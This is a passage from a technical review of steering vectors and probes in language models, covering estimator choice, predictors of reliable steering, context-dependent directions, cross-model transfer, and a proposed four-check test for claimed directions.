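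For sycophancy, the best estimator depends on which of the two measures is used. At strength 1, steering with the mean difference raised judged sycophancy on arithmetic from 1.04 to 9.42, but its effect on the model's judgement was −0.92. At the positive strengths with reported scores, the attention direction never raised judged sycophancy on arithmetic above 1.1. The mean difference was therefore the only direction that worked when measured by generated text, though at strength 1 it lowered coherence from 8.17 to 4.17. At strength 2, coherence fell to 1.00, the lowest possible score, and the sycophancy disappeared.

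Pooling plausibly explains the exception in the model's judgement. The signal in the sycophancy replies lies mostly in the final answer, so averaging dilutes it. The attention probe can concentrate its weight on the answer, and in one example it gave the answer token 38% of the weight.

Weakening the signal can't be the whole explanation, since a direction that was too weak would not destroy coherence. The average probably also included something unrelated to sycophancy. This may be whether the user was right, because every sycophantic example contains a false claim and some of the others contain a true one. Steering with the last-token mean difference would have tested the explanation, but Bajwa and Poesio did not try it.

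Other evidence confirms that pooling matters for steering. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the activations used to estimate the direction. They averaged success rates over three models and several ways of computing the vector.

| Text used | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
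| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The last token of a prompt worked best, even though the target behaviour had not yet appeared in the text. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering directions come from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. But when the text included an answer, averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token. The sycophancy activations also came from finished replies, so it is uncertain whether using the last token would have made the mean difference work there.

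### What predicts reliable steering

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. They estimated each mean difference from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering helped on average, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

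Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours steered reliably. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean. The other is the separation of the classes along the mean difference,

$$d'=\frac{|m_1-m_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of the two classes, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are their standard deviations. Behaviours with higher agreement and higher separation had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Both properties are cheap to compute before any steering.

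In Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the spread of the differences' lengths, relative to their average, did not distinguish reliable behaviours from unreliable ones. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean difference for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their mean shorter. If all differences have the same length, this ratio is one divided by the agreement, so ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to average cosines of 0.5 and 0.25.

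Low agreement does not mean that the average is poorly estimated. With a ratio of 4, the squared scatter of a single difference around the mean is $4^2-1=15$ times the squared length of the mean. The expected cosine between an average of $n$ pairs and the true mean is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+15/n}},$$

or 0.95 for 150 pairs. The thesis reports a matching result. Averages of 150 randomly chosen pairs, drawn 25 times for each behaviour, mostly had a cosine above 0.95 with the average of 500. The mean difference can therefore be stable and still steer many questions the wrong way.

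Changing the prompts to make the differences agree more doesn't help steering much either. When Braun added instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were usually enough for a cosine above 0.95. Yet none of the seven prompt formats steered clearly better than the others, probably because the instructions add the same difference to every pair, which raises agreement without making the behaviour itself more consistent. The formats also produced different directions for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, so several distinct directions can steer about equally well.

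In the thesis, discriminant analysis separated the classes completely and logistic regression left only minimal overlap, even for behaviours that steered poorly. But these scores came from the 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, and with 4,096 coordinates, good separation of so few examples is weak evidence that they would separate new data. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang's related finding that probes can reach high accuracy on control tasks with random labels.

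### When the direction changes with the context

One cause of low agreement is that the concept's direction differs between contexts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* measures this for 20 concepts in three models, with five pairs of instructions applied to each of 100 questions. Its measure, granularity, is

$$G=\frac{\gamma}{A},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average cosine between differences from the same question, and $A$ is the average over all pairs of differences. A value well above 1 means that the instructions agree on a direction within each question, but this direction rotates from one question to the next. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score. Concepts with high granularity also needed more attempts to find a good layer and strength.

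The paper also divides the variation in direction by source. On average, 42% came from the question, 16% from the instructions and 42% from the particular combination of the two. Even if the differences were random, about 20% would appear to come from the question, because each question's average is taken over only five differences. The measured 42% is about twice that, and concepts with a large question effect in one model tended to have one in the others. This supports the view that the rotation is a property of the concepts or of how models represent them.

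Robust averaging cannot fix the problem when the correct direction varies by context. Suppose the correct direction is $(1,0)$ in 60% of contexts and $(0,1)$ in the other 40%. The mean is $(0.6,0.4)$, which has a cosine of 0.83 with the first direction and 0.55 with the second. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are both exactly $(1,0)$, which has a cosine of 0 with the second direction. Both medians treat the examples from the minority of contexts as outliers, although nothing is wrong with those examples.

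The limit applies to every estimator that returns a single vector. If $k$ contexts have perpendicular unit directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$, any unit vector $v$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot u_i)^2\le 1,$$

so its cosine with at least one of them is at most $1/\sqrt k$. With four contexts, some context gets no more than half the effect of its own direction. More data and better averaging cannot change this, but using a different direction in each context can.

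Attempts to improve the single vector had little success. For eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, giving more weight to consistent instructions left the vector almost identical and changed the steering score by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping the least consistent pair of instructions lowered the score by 0.7 points. Steering along the main axis of variation between questions lowered it by 18.8 points, because that axis describes how the contexts differ. Averaging unit-length differences helps when a few long ones dominate, but it doesn't address rotation.

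### Transfer to another model

A direction can't move directly from one model to another, because the two activation spaces have different coordinates and often different sizes. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran 12,800 neutral texts through pairs of models and fitted linear maps between their activations:

$$h_B\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A+b,\qquad h_A\approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B+c.$$

A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it moves forward as $M_{A\to B}\,d$. A probe instead assigns a score to an activation. Substituting the second map into the score $w\cdot h_A$ gives

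$$w\cdot h_A\approx \left(M_{B\to A}^\top w\right)\cdot h_B+w\cdot c,$$

so the transferred probe is $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. The two kinds of direction need different maps, for the same reason that filters and patterns differ.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, both ways for each pair. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of the margin above 0.5 reaches 0.89. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, this share was lower than the share of above-chance AUROC that the transferred probe kept.

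Some of the gap arises because AUROC can't exceed 1, so strong and very strong probes get similar scores. On the $d'$ scale, probes kept 65–79%, and steering kept a smaller share in only nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may have harmed steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

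Transfer is evidence that the models represent something similar, but it may not be the intended concept. For example, if texts with different labels also differ in length, a probe that detects length could transfer just as well, because both models can represent length.

### A minimum test for a claimed direction

Four checks cover the main ways in which a direction can mislead.

1. **Resample the training data.** Draw pairs with replacement, re-estimate the direction each time, and report how much its angle and its effect vary. In the example with ten matched pairs, 35% of such samples leave out the extreme pair ($0.9^{10}$), and each of these gives a direction 79 degrees from the original estimate. Resampling only the test examples would miss this, because the direction stays fixed.
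2. **Change the dataset.** Use new topics, formats and sources, including texts in which the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed. Report each dataset separately, since a combined score mostly reflects the largest one.
3. **Compare with random directions of equal strength.** For detection, the random directions show how much separation arises by chance. For steering, they should have the same length or, better, the same side effect on neutral text.
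4. **Repeat without the outlier dimensions.** Mask them before estimation and run the other checks again. If the AUROC falls on familiar texts but not on new ones, the outlier dimensions were probably a shortcut.

The random direction used in the third check is a weak control when activations contain extreme values. It spreads its length roughly evenly over the coordinates, so two outlier dimensions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.05% of its squared length. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B calculation, the same two dimensions held 99% of the variance and could dominate any mean difference. A stricter control is to swap the two texts in a randomly chosen half of the pairs and recompute the mean difference. This control direction is exposed to the same outliers as the real one but has no consistent link to the concept. If the real direction had no such link either, it would outperform all of 99 such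 controls only about 1% of the time.

None of the main studies discussed here ran all four checks:

| Study | Resampled the data | Changed the dataset | Random directions | Without outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Test examples only | Yes | No | No |
| Braun and colleagues, with the thesis | Yes | No, only the training prompts | No | No |
| *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* | No | No, only new questions | No | No |
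| Sadeghi and Becker | Test examples only | No, only the training texts | For one concept | No |

In the earlier test of steering towards "I don't know", Sadeghi and Becker compared the mean difference with random directions that had the same side effect. The mean difference raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points, while the random directions raised it by only 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma, so most of the effect was specific to the direction.

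The missing outlier check could affect Bajwa and Poesio's comparison in particular. They averaged over content tokens in a Llama-3.1 model, where coordinate 788 can dominate the variance. They standardized the activations for their logistic probes, which limited this coordinate's influence, but computed mean differences from the raw values. The different treatment of this coordinate may explain some of the apparent difference between the estimators.
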